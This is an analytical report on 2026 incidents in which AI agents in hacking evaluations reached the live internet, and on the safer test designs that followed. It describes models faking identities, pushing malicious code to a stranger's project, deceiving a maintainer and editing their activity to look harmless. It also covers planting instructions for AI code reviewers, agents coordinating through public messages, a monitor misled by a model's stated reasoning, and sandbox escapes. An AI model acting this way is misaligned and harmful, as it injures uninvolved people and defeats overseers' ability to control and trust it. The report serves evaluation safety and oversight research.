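In answers to follow-up questions, Opus 4.7 already identified the company as real 89% of the time, but it also claimed 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the system, usually on the assumption that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. More evidence that the company was real therefore made almost no difference. The published percentages are consistent with 48 reruns for each change, in which case the difference between 69% and 67% is one rerun.

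Evidence about permission had a much larger effect. After the notice appeared on the website, Opus 4.7 mostly just read pages and data, and attempted something more aggressive in only about 2% of reruns. An evaluator could therefore have prevented most of the harm in this incident by setting a clear scope, without trying to convince the model that anything was real. Opus 4.7 questioned unprompted who owned the website or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns, but it always conceded that it lacked permission when researchers asked who had granted it.

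The results for **Mythos 5** are more worrying. The table's figures come from just before it committed to publishing the package. When there were signs of a real system, the share of reruns in which it mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. At an earlier point, while it was still exploring, the evidence also made little difference to how often it acted.

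When told directly that the connection led to the live public internet, Mythos 5 no longer published the package by its original route. In 22% of these reruns, it then searched for a simulated way to do the same thing. This is consistent with the model trying to avoid harming real systems but accepting that a system was real only when the evidence was overwhelming.

Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 that it could act only on the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% when three of its own turns had followed the reminder. It never stopped without one. These reruns began in the middle of an attack, so stating the limit at the start might work better by keeping the attack from beginning. But the Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions, and an evaluator should not rely on one sentence in the original prompt to restrain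 a model for that long.

Resampling also weakened the most reassuring result from July. When Anthropic re-ran the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When a fictitious company name replaced the real one, the model never stopped. The model therefore responded to evidence that a company was real, but not reliably.

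Whether it would have stopped eventually depends on how the decisions are related. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, then

chance of stopping within 200 actions = 1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 68%

If the model instead tended to repeat its earlier decision, the chance could be much lower. Anthropic does not know which description is more accurate.

The resampling experiments are limited because another Claude model invented the results of any new tool calls, and AI graders classified most of what happened. The reruns also kept the earlier part of each transcript, so a model may have continued an attack partly because it appeared to have started one. Each experiment used a single incident, chosen because something had gone wrong. The results are better evidence for how a change affected a model in that situation than for how often the model would cause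 similar harm elsewhere.

Anthropic also gave the same transcripts to newer models. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 declined to continue on the next turn about 23% of the time, Claude Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 100%. In the internal research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost always continued. A newer model might respond differently if it had made all the earlier decisions itself.

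### The simulated replication

Anthropic tested complete runs in a scenario built with an internal version of Petri. The target model had access to a simulated internet and received a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going outside the stated scope. An auditor model tried to draw out misconduct. Anthropic counted an action as severely harmful if the target model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

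Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Some older models had lower rates than both, including Opus 4.7 at 22% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 12%, so the results do not show steady improvement from one model to the next. The auditor was trying to cause misconduct, which probably made all the rates higher than they would be in a fixed test.

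These figures are hard to interpret because the environment really was simulated. In 76% of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people and organisations it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also caused severe harm only in runs where they expressed a belief that the environment was fake. All three models were right that there were no real victims.

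A high rate could therefore mean that a model invents excuses for harmful behaviour, or that it correctly noticed a poor simulation and knew that nobody would be hurt. A model that did the latter might be safe on the real internet. The rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Anthropic did not repeat its detailed analysis of biased reasoning on these runs.

Making the simulation more convincing would help, but the people the auditor invents still write like language models. Testing on the real internet would remove this problem but expose strangers to the behaviour the test is meant to measure. The incident transcripts contain evidence from the real internet, so the resampling results are a useful check on the simulation. These results support the finding that Mythos 5 was especially willing to publish the package, but they are more mixed for Opus 5.

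Anthropic ran another set of simulated tests on ordinary programming tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated company. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs.

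Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it now believes that it made a mistake by leaving out some impossible training tasks, which rewarded the model for accepting failure. It had trained one version on these tasks but was unsure of their quality, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazier. Another version was trained without them and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, a version with more training on tasks of this kind had an average score for biased reasoning of about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10 (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

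### Searching through old tests

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It used AI agents to search 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found the first three incidents by the next day. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff discovered that the agents had missed a group of runs that also had internet access, which included the January incident.

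The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but four cases are too few to show that a search is thorough. A search with a 30% chance of missing each incident would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the wider search.

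Another weakness of using Claude to review the transcripts is that it can miss harm visible in a model's actions when it also reads the model's justifications for them. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor based on Opus 4.8, which flagged only about 1% of the actions. The monitor had concluded that the attack was allowed because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The wider search did find this incident, so its reviewer was not misled in the same way.

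Irregular faces a similar difficulty in spotting incidents during a test, because its logs are full of attacks that the model is supposed to carry out and the incidents usually began only after hundreds of turns. An alarm for any connection to an outside address would have been easier to interpret than these logs, since Anthropic's tests were not meant to have such connections. Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

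Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The investigation was initially to last eight weeks, and METR was to have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who could share confidential information. METR had not published its findings by early December 2026. It did publish a separate report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed from that report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so access to confidential material does not guarantee that METR will be able to publish it.

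## The UK AI Security Institute's test with deliberate internet access

UK AISI gave models internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's models had reached the internet by mistake. During a hacking test in late July 2026, two models used that access to act against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented people to vouch for it.

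### Why the institute allowed internet access

The institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most that each model could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a capable human attacker would have internet access, and the agents also needed it to download tools. Neither choice was unusual, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes internet access as standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time.

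The institute compared an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times across the two ranges, and each agent had to capture a flag.

The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems. This sandbox protected the institute but not people on the public internet, whom the agents could reach without escaping, through a connection the institute had given them. The institute also reports that no agent tried to break out or attack its systems. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later analysis, as summarised in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which found that Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six runs. The institute may count that computer as part of the sandbox.

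AISI stresses that the public cannot buy these models in the configuration it tested, though the version some customers receive may be closer to it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

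The institute found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond what the test allowed.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted outside the limits in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The other five models never did, but this is weak evidence that they reliably stay within the limits, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in 10% of runs would still complete nine runs without misbehaving about 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

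Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's attempt at a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches a target through software that the target installs. The agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, searched there for related projects, and chose one without properly checking whether it was connected to the target. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test.

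XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 got around GitHub's sign-up checks, partly by using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It submitted a malicious code change, emailed the maintainer to urge approval, and created several fake identities to add to the pressure. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it, and tried to put the code back. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It kept going until it had used all the tokens the run allowed.

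As part of the same effort, the agent sent people messages and files meant to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. Anthropic reviewed the eight other Mythos 5 runs and found that the model tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers in five of them. The model also published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's account. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic judged it about as serious as the earlier incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package.

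Agents in separate runs also cooperated. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. OpenAI's agents had shared notes in a similar way through a company package service, but the GitHub messages were public, so anyone could have followed the instructions.

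As in OpenAI's test, the sharing also weakens the measurement. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of runs = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between runs were 0.1, the 43 runs would give the evaluator about as much information as eight independent runs. The 0.1 is an invented figure, and the sharing may have affected only a few runs, but the example shows that a small amount of cooperation can greatly reduce the value of a large test.

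### Who stopped the attack

The malicious code failed because people outside the institute were careful. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment built for such code, and a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded and that the outcome depended on human vigilance.

The institute noticed the unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the code change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so it had continued for up to three days. The alert depended partly on luck, since the agent used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions.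 An agent that had opened an account over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. This finding doesn't count the trouble caused to a maintainer, who had to deal with a campaign of deception, or to someone else who spent time inspecting the code. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service, and it worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. None of these people had agreed to help test an AI model. The Record reports that this and similar incidents raised questions about who is liable for such harm and how evaluators should disclose it.

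The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. It also began searching its older tests for similar behaviour, and iTnews reported that it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing nearly four million messages. At one minute per message, reading them would take one person over 30 years of full-time work, so software has to do most of the reading. Software can miss cases, a risk Anthropic also found when it searched its own records.

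### The causes the institute names

AISI attributes the behaviour first to persistence. The task was hard, and the agent kept looking for another way to complete it. Some prompts made this worse by mistakenly forbidding the part of the network needed for the intended solution, which implied that no permitted solution existed. Mythos 5 received such a prompt in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden part in seven of them. This count is separate from the ten runs with unsanctioned actions on the internet.

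Correcting the prompts would probably have helped but would not have been enough, because the institute saw unsanctioned behaviour even in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

Open internet access was the only cause that all 19 actions required, and the lack of live monitoring let them continue. A live monitor would have had many opportunities to intervene, since creating several fake identities and writing to strangers takes many steps.

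The institute also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access) or to limit their use of the internet. It explains that models with safety training had not clearly needed such instructions. The seven attacks on the forbidden route suggest that Mythos 5 would not always have followed them, at least when it saw no permitted way to finish.

AISI had decided with earlier models that the risk of open internet access was acceptable, and its most important admission is that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had recent reasons to do so. On 21 July, four days before its own incident began, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, which was a warning about what agents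 might do if given open internet access.

### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real

The institute's first report left open whether Mythos 5 understood it was acting against real people. Willison quotes the technical version, which describes this as "uncertain". On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic each published a further analysis. AISI (2026) describes its investigation as a way to learn how alignment failures contributed to the incident alongside security failures.

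In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the main incident without internet access. When a run produces more text than the model can read at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another model imitated the tools.

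The original summary described real people as "personas" and parts of the real internet as simulated, so the model later read a wrong guess from early in the run as established fact. The researchers replaced this with neutral language before starting their experiments, so the original wording can't explain the results.

They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was using the real internet. They tested Mythos 5 in 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. More clarifications did not lower the attack rate, and with all 16 the model continued the attack in every run.

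The clarifications did change Mythos 5's answers when the researchers asked it directly. With about four clarifications, most of its answers acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The model therefore had enough information and could interpret it correctly, but did not act on it.

An explicit instruction had a much greater effect. When the researchers added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues are right to find the three remaining attacks concerning, but the instruction prevented most attacks after 16 statements about reality had prevented none. Anthropic had similarly found that Claude Opus 4.7 responded much more to a prohibition than to evidence that a company was real. The instruction might also work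 better in the original prompt, where an evaluator would normally put it, than in a summary of the model's own work.

### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models whether the maintainer was real and examined their reasons. They identified 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that an AI ran the project because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Other arguments were circular. The model reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, that attacking the maintainer was the only one left, and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise.

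All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them well. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task. They did not have the information about training needed to test this.

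The one-sidedness is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the maintainer really was a person and a bad argument for that conclusion would have been easier to overlook. The difference between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is stronger evidence because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of which arguments are valid.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack even though they acknowledged, when asked, that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear for just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

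Every replay also began with an attack already under way. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The replays are therefore much better evidence of how hard it is to get a model to abandon an attack than of how often it would start one.

### Why the results for newer models are hard to read

To measure how often models start such attacks, Järviniemi and colleagues used Petri to simulate 100 different hacking challenges. Each had a permitted target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether the model delivered malicious code to an outsider and, if it did not, what it wrote in its reasoning.

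| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
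| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but OpenAI's newer models attacked more often than GPT-5.5. A low attack rate does not always mean restraint. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, and it might have done so if the attack had been easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of space for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

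Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement in Claude models came from better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a model never attacks when it suspects a test. Then

observed attack rate = (1 − *s*) × *r*

where *s* is the share of runs in which it suspects a test and *r* is its attack rate in the other runs. If Opus 5 were as willing to attack as Mythos 5 whenever it was unsuspecting, it would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs to bring its rate down to 1%. If it suspected one in only half of the runs, its rate in the other half would be 2%, still a large improvement on Mythos 5.

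Awareness could therefore explain the whole improvement only if the newer models almost always suspected a test. This is possible, because models do not always write down their suspicions. A model might also become suspicious when an attack becomes possible, which is the only moment that affects the score. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. The institute's results are consistent with this, but they can't show how much it contributed.

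GPT-6 Astra's measured attack rate could be too high rather than too low, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. The results were in fact fabricated, so its attack rate is hard to interpret for the same reason as the rates in Anthropic's simulated replication. Its actions still broke the stated scope. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously even when a model calls its environment simulated, because Mythos 5 had also called real people simulated.

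### The case for and against internet access in this test

The best argument for the open connection is that a test without one may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model. Human intruders download tools, read documentation and look up known flaws, and a model that cannot do the same could fail for reasons that would not apply in a real attack. The connection also revealed behaviour the institute had not anticipated. The later simulations show that evaluators can study this behaviour without involving strangers, but the institute built them after learning from the incident what to look for.

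Simulations are also becoming less reliable for this purpose. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it recognised the simulation too often. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models, though it took no real-world actions and caused no harm. The size of the difference is uncertain because Astra was aware of the simulation.

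These benefits do not justify the access that the agents had in July. The flag was inside a simulated network, and the agents needed the internet mainly for tools, which the institute could have supplied in advance. Agents can look things up without permission to open accounts or write to people. The exercise was also meant to compare two cyber ranges, which the institute could have done under the same conditions without internet access on either. It already used finer network controls in all its evaluations outside the cyber ranges.

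The open connection did not make the situation reliably convincing, since Mythos 5 treated real people as invented characters. An evaluator who believed that internet access improved the scores could have tested this by running a few models on the same range with and without a carefully limited connection. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its hacking tests, and anyone who wants it must first justify it.

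## Safer test designs after the 2026 incidents and what they cost

OpenAI and Anthropic also cut their hacking tests off from the internet after the July incidents. Both companies and UK AISI added protections meant to work even if a connection stays open by mistake. None of the three has published the total cost, though OpenAI has given a figure for monitoring.

| Measure | Purpose | Announced by |
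|---|---|---|
| Network limits | Keep an agent's actions away from outsiders | OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI |
| Stated scope | Tell the agent which systems it may act on | Anthropic |
| Checks that the sandbox is sealed | Find open connections and flaws before a test starts | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Live monitoring | Notice forbidden actions while there is time to stop them | OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI |
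| Fast halt orders | End a run soon after someone decides to | OpenAI |
| Solvability checks | Find tasks that leave an agent no permitted way to finish | Anthropic, UK AISI |
| Rules for outside partners | Apply the same protections wherever a test runs | Anthropic |

### Network limits and OpenAI's autumn pause

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI restricted its riskiest research to a stored copy of the web. Other research could still use live pages if staff approved each case, according to OpenAI's technical report.

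On 20 September 2026, an agent was training on a search task that was supposed to use only the stored copy. The agent found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reports that the run continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert, until staff shut it down manually.

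OpenAI abandoned that training run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During those 11 days, OpenAI looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers of its network. It now gives its frontier models a stored version of the web during training instead of live internet access, as Kitson (2026) describes in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

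The autumn pause followed a two-week summer pause in reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives no figure for what this cost. The autumn pause also stopped evaluations, so for a time OpenAI learned less about the models that worried it most. When it moved work to more secure environments in August, it prioritized safety and alignment research, a sensible way to limit this kind of loss.

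The stored web also makes training and tests less realistic, because its pages never change and it can't respond when an agent fills in a form or opens an account. Anthropic accepted a similar loss in October, when it cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions.

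### The 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the computers that generate the model's text, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop command. A central switch matters because some research runs are very large, such as the one in which OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluids. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay comes from how the system temporarily stores permission checks, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

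In September, ending the run took about two and a half hours from the alert, roughly 257 times the new 35-second target. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the run. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. If they had used all 30 minutes in September, the agent would have been online for about 43 minutes.

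The 30-minute rule may therefore matter more than the switch. On 27 June, before the Hugging Face break-in, staff had an accurate alert and let the run continue. A faster switch would not have changed that decision, but requiring a pause unless staff could rule out a problem might have.

OpenAI has not published what Control Room cost to build. The system stops model output if Control Room itself fails, so a fault could interrupt all the frontier research connected to it. That risk is reasonable for a company training dangerous models, and interruptions matter much less to an evaluator who can repeat the test.

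### Monitoring while a test runs

OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that use little computing and check a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions and can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. At that rate, a test that uses $100,000 of computing would cost about $120,000 with monitoring, though the overhead varies a lot between types of work.

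The total cost to OpenAI is unknown because the company has not disclosed how much of its computing it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers.

Monitoring also takes staff time. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 hacking runs. If one in a thousand such runs raised a false alarm, and each alarm took half an hour to resolve, staff would spend about 70 hours on them. The real rate could be much higher, because most behaviour in a hacking test would be alarming anywhere else.

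Anthropic relies more on automatic action. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than waiting for staff, but a false alarm ends a legitimate run. The stopped runs may also be the ones in which the agent was most persistent, and so most likely to succeed. Counting them all as failures could underestimate what the model can do, so it would be better to report them separately.

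UK AISI is adding monitors that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. It has not published their cost.

### Checks before a test starts

Anthropic now wants evaluators to check every sandbox before each evaluation. A short script that tries to reach an outside address would take seconds to run and probably would have revealed the open connection behind all four of Anthropic's incidents.

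Finding unknown flaws in a sandbox takes far more resources than checking for known ones. Anthropic recommends having the model under test look for a way out, without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. An evaluation may include thousands of runs, which could expose flaws that a few attempts would miss. If a model finds a particular flaw once in 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A thorough check could therefore use as much computing as the evaluation itself.

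**Solvability checks** mostly take expert time. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated company network, so checking it by hand would take about half a working week. Staff could record the solution once and have a program repeat it after every change to the network. Faults are common enough to justify this effort. In a month-long freeze that began in April, before the July incidents, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training environments, including broken tasks and tasks a model could complete by cheating.

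These checks also limit what a test can measure. Anthropic asks partners to confirm that a task is solvable in principle, and UK AISI checks that the intended route works. Either rule could exclude the unsolved tasks that are most useful for revealing a new ability. OpenAI is instead training its model with rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Outside evaluators can't retrain the model, but they can still give it a way to give up.

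**Stating the scope** takes almost no effort. Anthropic advises writing an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the model has no access. If someone has left a connection open, as happened in Anthropic's own tests, the claim is false but the instruction still applies. A written scope also takes away little realism, because companies give one to the human security testers they hire.

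### Anthropic's pause and its rules for outside partners

After the incidents, Anthropic paused hacking tests by outside evaluators on its unreleased models. It had resumed them under new rules by 31 August. The pause lasted at most 39 days if it began on 23 July, when the company stopped all its hacking tests. During the pause, outside evaluators lost working time and Anthropic had less independent evidence about its models.

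The new rules apply to every organisation that tests an unreleased Claude model with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox's only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators must also state the scope, validate the tasks and monitor runs continuously. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

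These checks need time that evaluators often lack. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to test a model before release, so a day spent checking the sandbox would take a third to a half of that time. Evaluators can prepare some of the tasks in advance, but they can't ask an unreleased model to look for flaws before they get access to it. Developers that impose these rules therefore need to provide models earlier or accept that evaluators will complete fewer runs.

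Anthropic's largest published staffing figure is only loosely related to test design. Starting in April, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their goals by early summer. If engineers spent an average of two months on this, the total was about 25 person-years. Most of the work came before the July incidents and protected the whole company. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by third parties.

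### Four ways to install a package

An evaluator who removes live access has to replace whatever the agent needed it for. For example, if an agent in a hacking test tries to install a software package that analyses recorded network traffic, the evaluator could supply the package in several ways.

| Substitute | What the agent can do | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded copies | Install the real package from a local store | New releases and anything nobody thought to save |
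| A list of permitted addresses | Install the current package from its public source | Other websites and exact repeatability |
| A simulated internet | Search for packages, open accounts and publish its own | Working software, unless the evaluator adds real packages |
| Real systems whose owners consent | Use a real package service and deal with the people who run it | A free choice of targets, and people who don't expect a test |

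Downloaded copies suit this task best. The agent runs the same installation command and gets the same software as a human attacker, and every model being compared has the same packages. The main public collection of Python packages takes up tens of terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives, and most tests need only a small part of it. The evaluator must still choose which packages to include and keep the copies up to date. The service that supplies them must also be isolated from the internet, since OpenAI's agents got out through a package service that could fetch new software.

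**A list of permitted addresses** is more convenient because nobody has to store the packages. But the public Python registry, where Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, would be one of the first addresses on any such list. The evaluator therefore has to control what an agent can do at each address as well as which addresses it can reach. For this task, the agent needs permission only to download, not to create accounts or upload anything. Someone also has to review requests for new addresses, which can delay a test.

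**A simulated internet** is most useful when the evaluator wants to know whether an agent *would* publish a malicious package. The registry can accept the upload, and imitated developers can respond, without risk to strangers. But a language model can't reliably write a large working program on demand, so the evaluator would need to add real packages from a local store. The agent may also recognise the imitation, as GPT-6 Astra often did in UK AISI's simulations.

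System owners who consent to testing can provide real software, real defenders and realistic complications. For example, a company might let an agent attack an internal package service while its security team tries to detect the attack. The evaluator has to negotiate the scope, arrange backups and agree with the company on who will repair any damage. The company's permission does not automatically cover its customers or its cloud provider. Many companies invite outsiders to look for security flaws, but their rules often forbid deceiving staff or running large automated attacks, so an evaluator would usually need a separate agreement for thousands of agent runs.

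### Whether capability tests still need live access

Supporters of live access worry most about underestimating a dangerous model. Nobody can predict everything a human attacker would look up, so a stored copy of the web will always lack something. If a model fails a task because the evaluator left out a useful page, the developer might release it with weak safeguards, and attackers would be the first to discover what it could do online. A prepared environment may also miss unexpected behaviour like that in UK AISI's July test.

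The arguments against live access include that an agent may find a published solution and that changing websites make models harder to compare. Most of the 2026 tests also had a prepared target, so an evaluator could have supplied the necessary tools and documents in advance. Live access also puts people outside the test at greater risk as models become more capable, and those people have no say in whether the extra information is worth that risk.

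Both sides depend on an empirical question, which is how much a well-prepared offline test lowers scores. An evaluator could answer it by running the same tasks with downloaded copies and with closely monitored, read-only access to live websites. When success rates are near 50%, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

runs per condition ≈ 4 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 400 runs in each condition, and 5 points would take about 1,600. UK AISI's July exercise had 122 runs. If the institute had divided them equally between online and offline conditions, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 25 points.

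This comparison would still not show whether permission to write to people or open accounts increases a model's abilities. Evaluators can study most of that in a simulation, and use consenting people when they need realistic replies. There is little reason to give models unrestricted access in hacking tests with a prepared target, and none of the three organisations now allows it by default. Anthropic and UK AISI both still allow exceptions, which makes sense as long as someone has to show what the live connection will add.

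OpenAI also still allows live access later in development, once a model has passed tests of its alignment and of how easily staff can monitor it. Employees can then use the model for real work with the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. Classifiers and monitors stay on, according to 日本時事新聞. This provides very realistic evidence about ordinary use, but it can't replace a test of maximum hacking ability, because the classifiers block the behaviour that such a test measures.

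### Who is legally responsible for a break-in

Legislators wrote computer-misuse laws with human intruders in mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The basic offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. If an AI agent broke into a system during a test, a prosecutor would therefore have to look at what the people running the test intended and knew.

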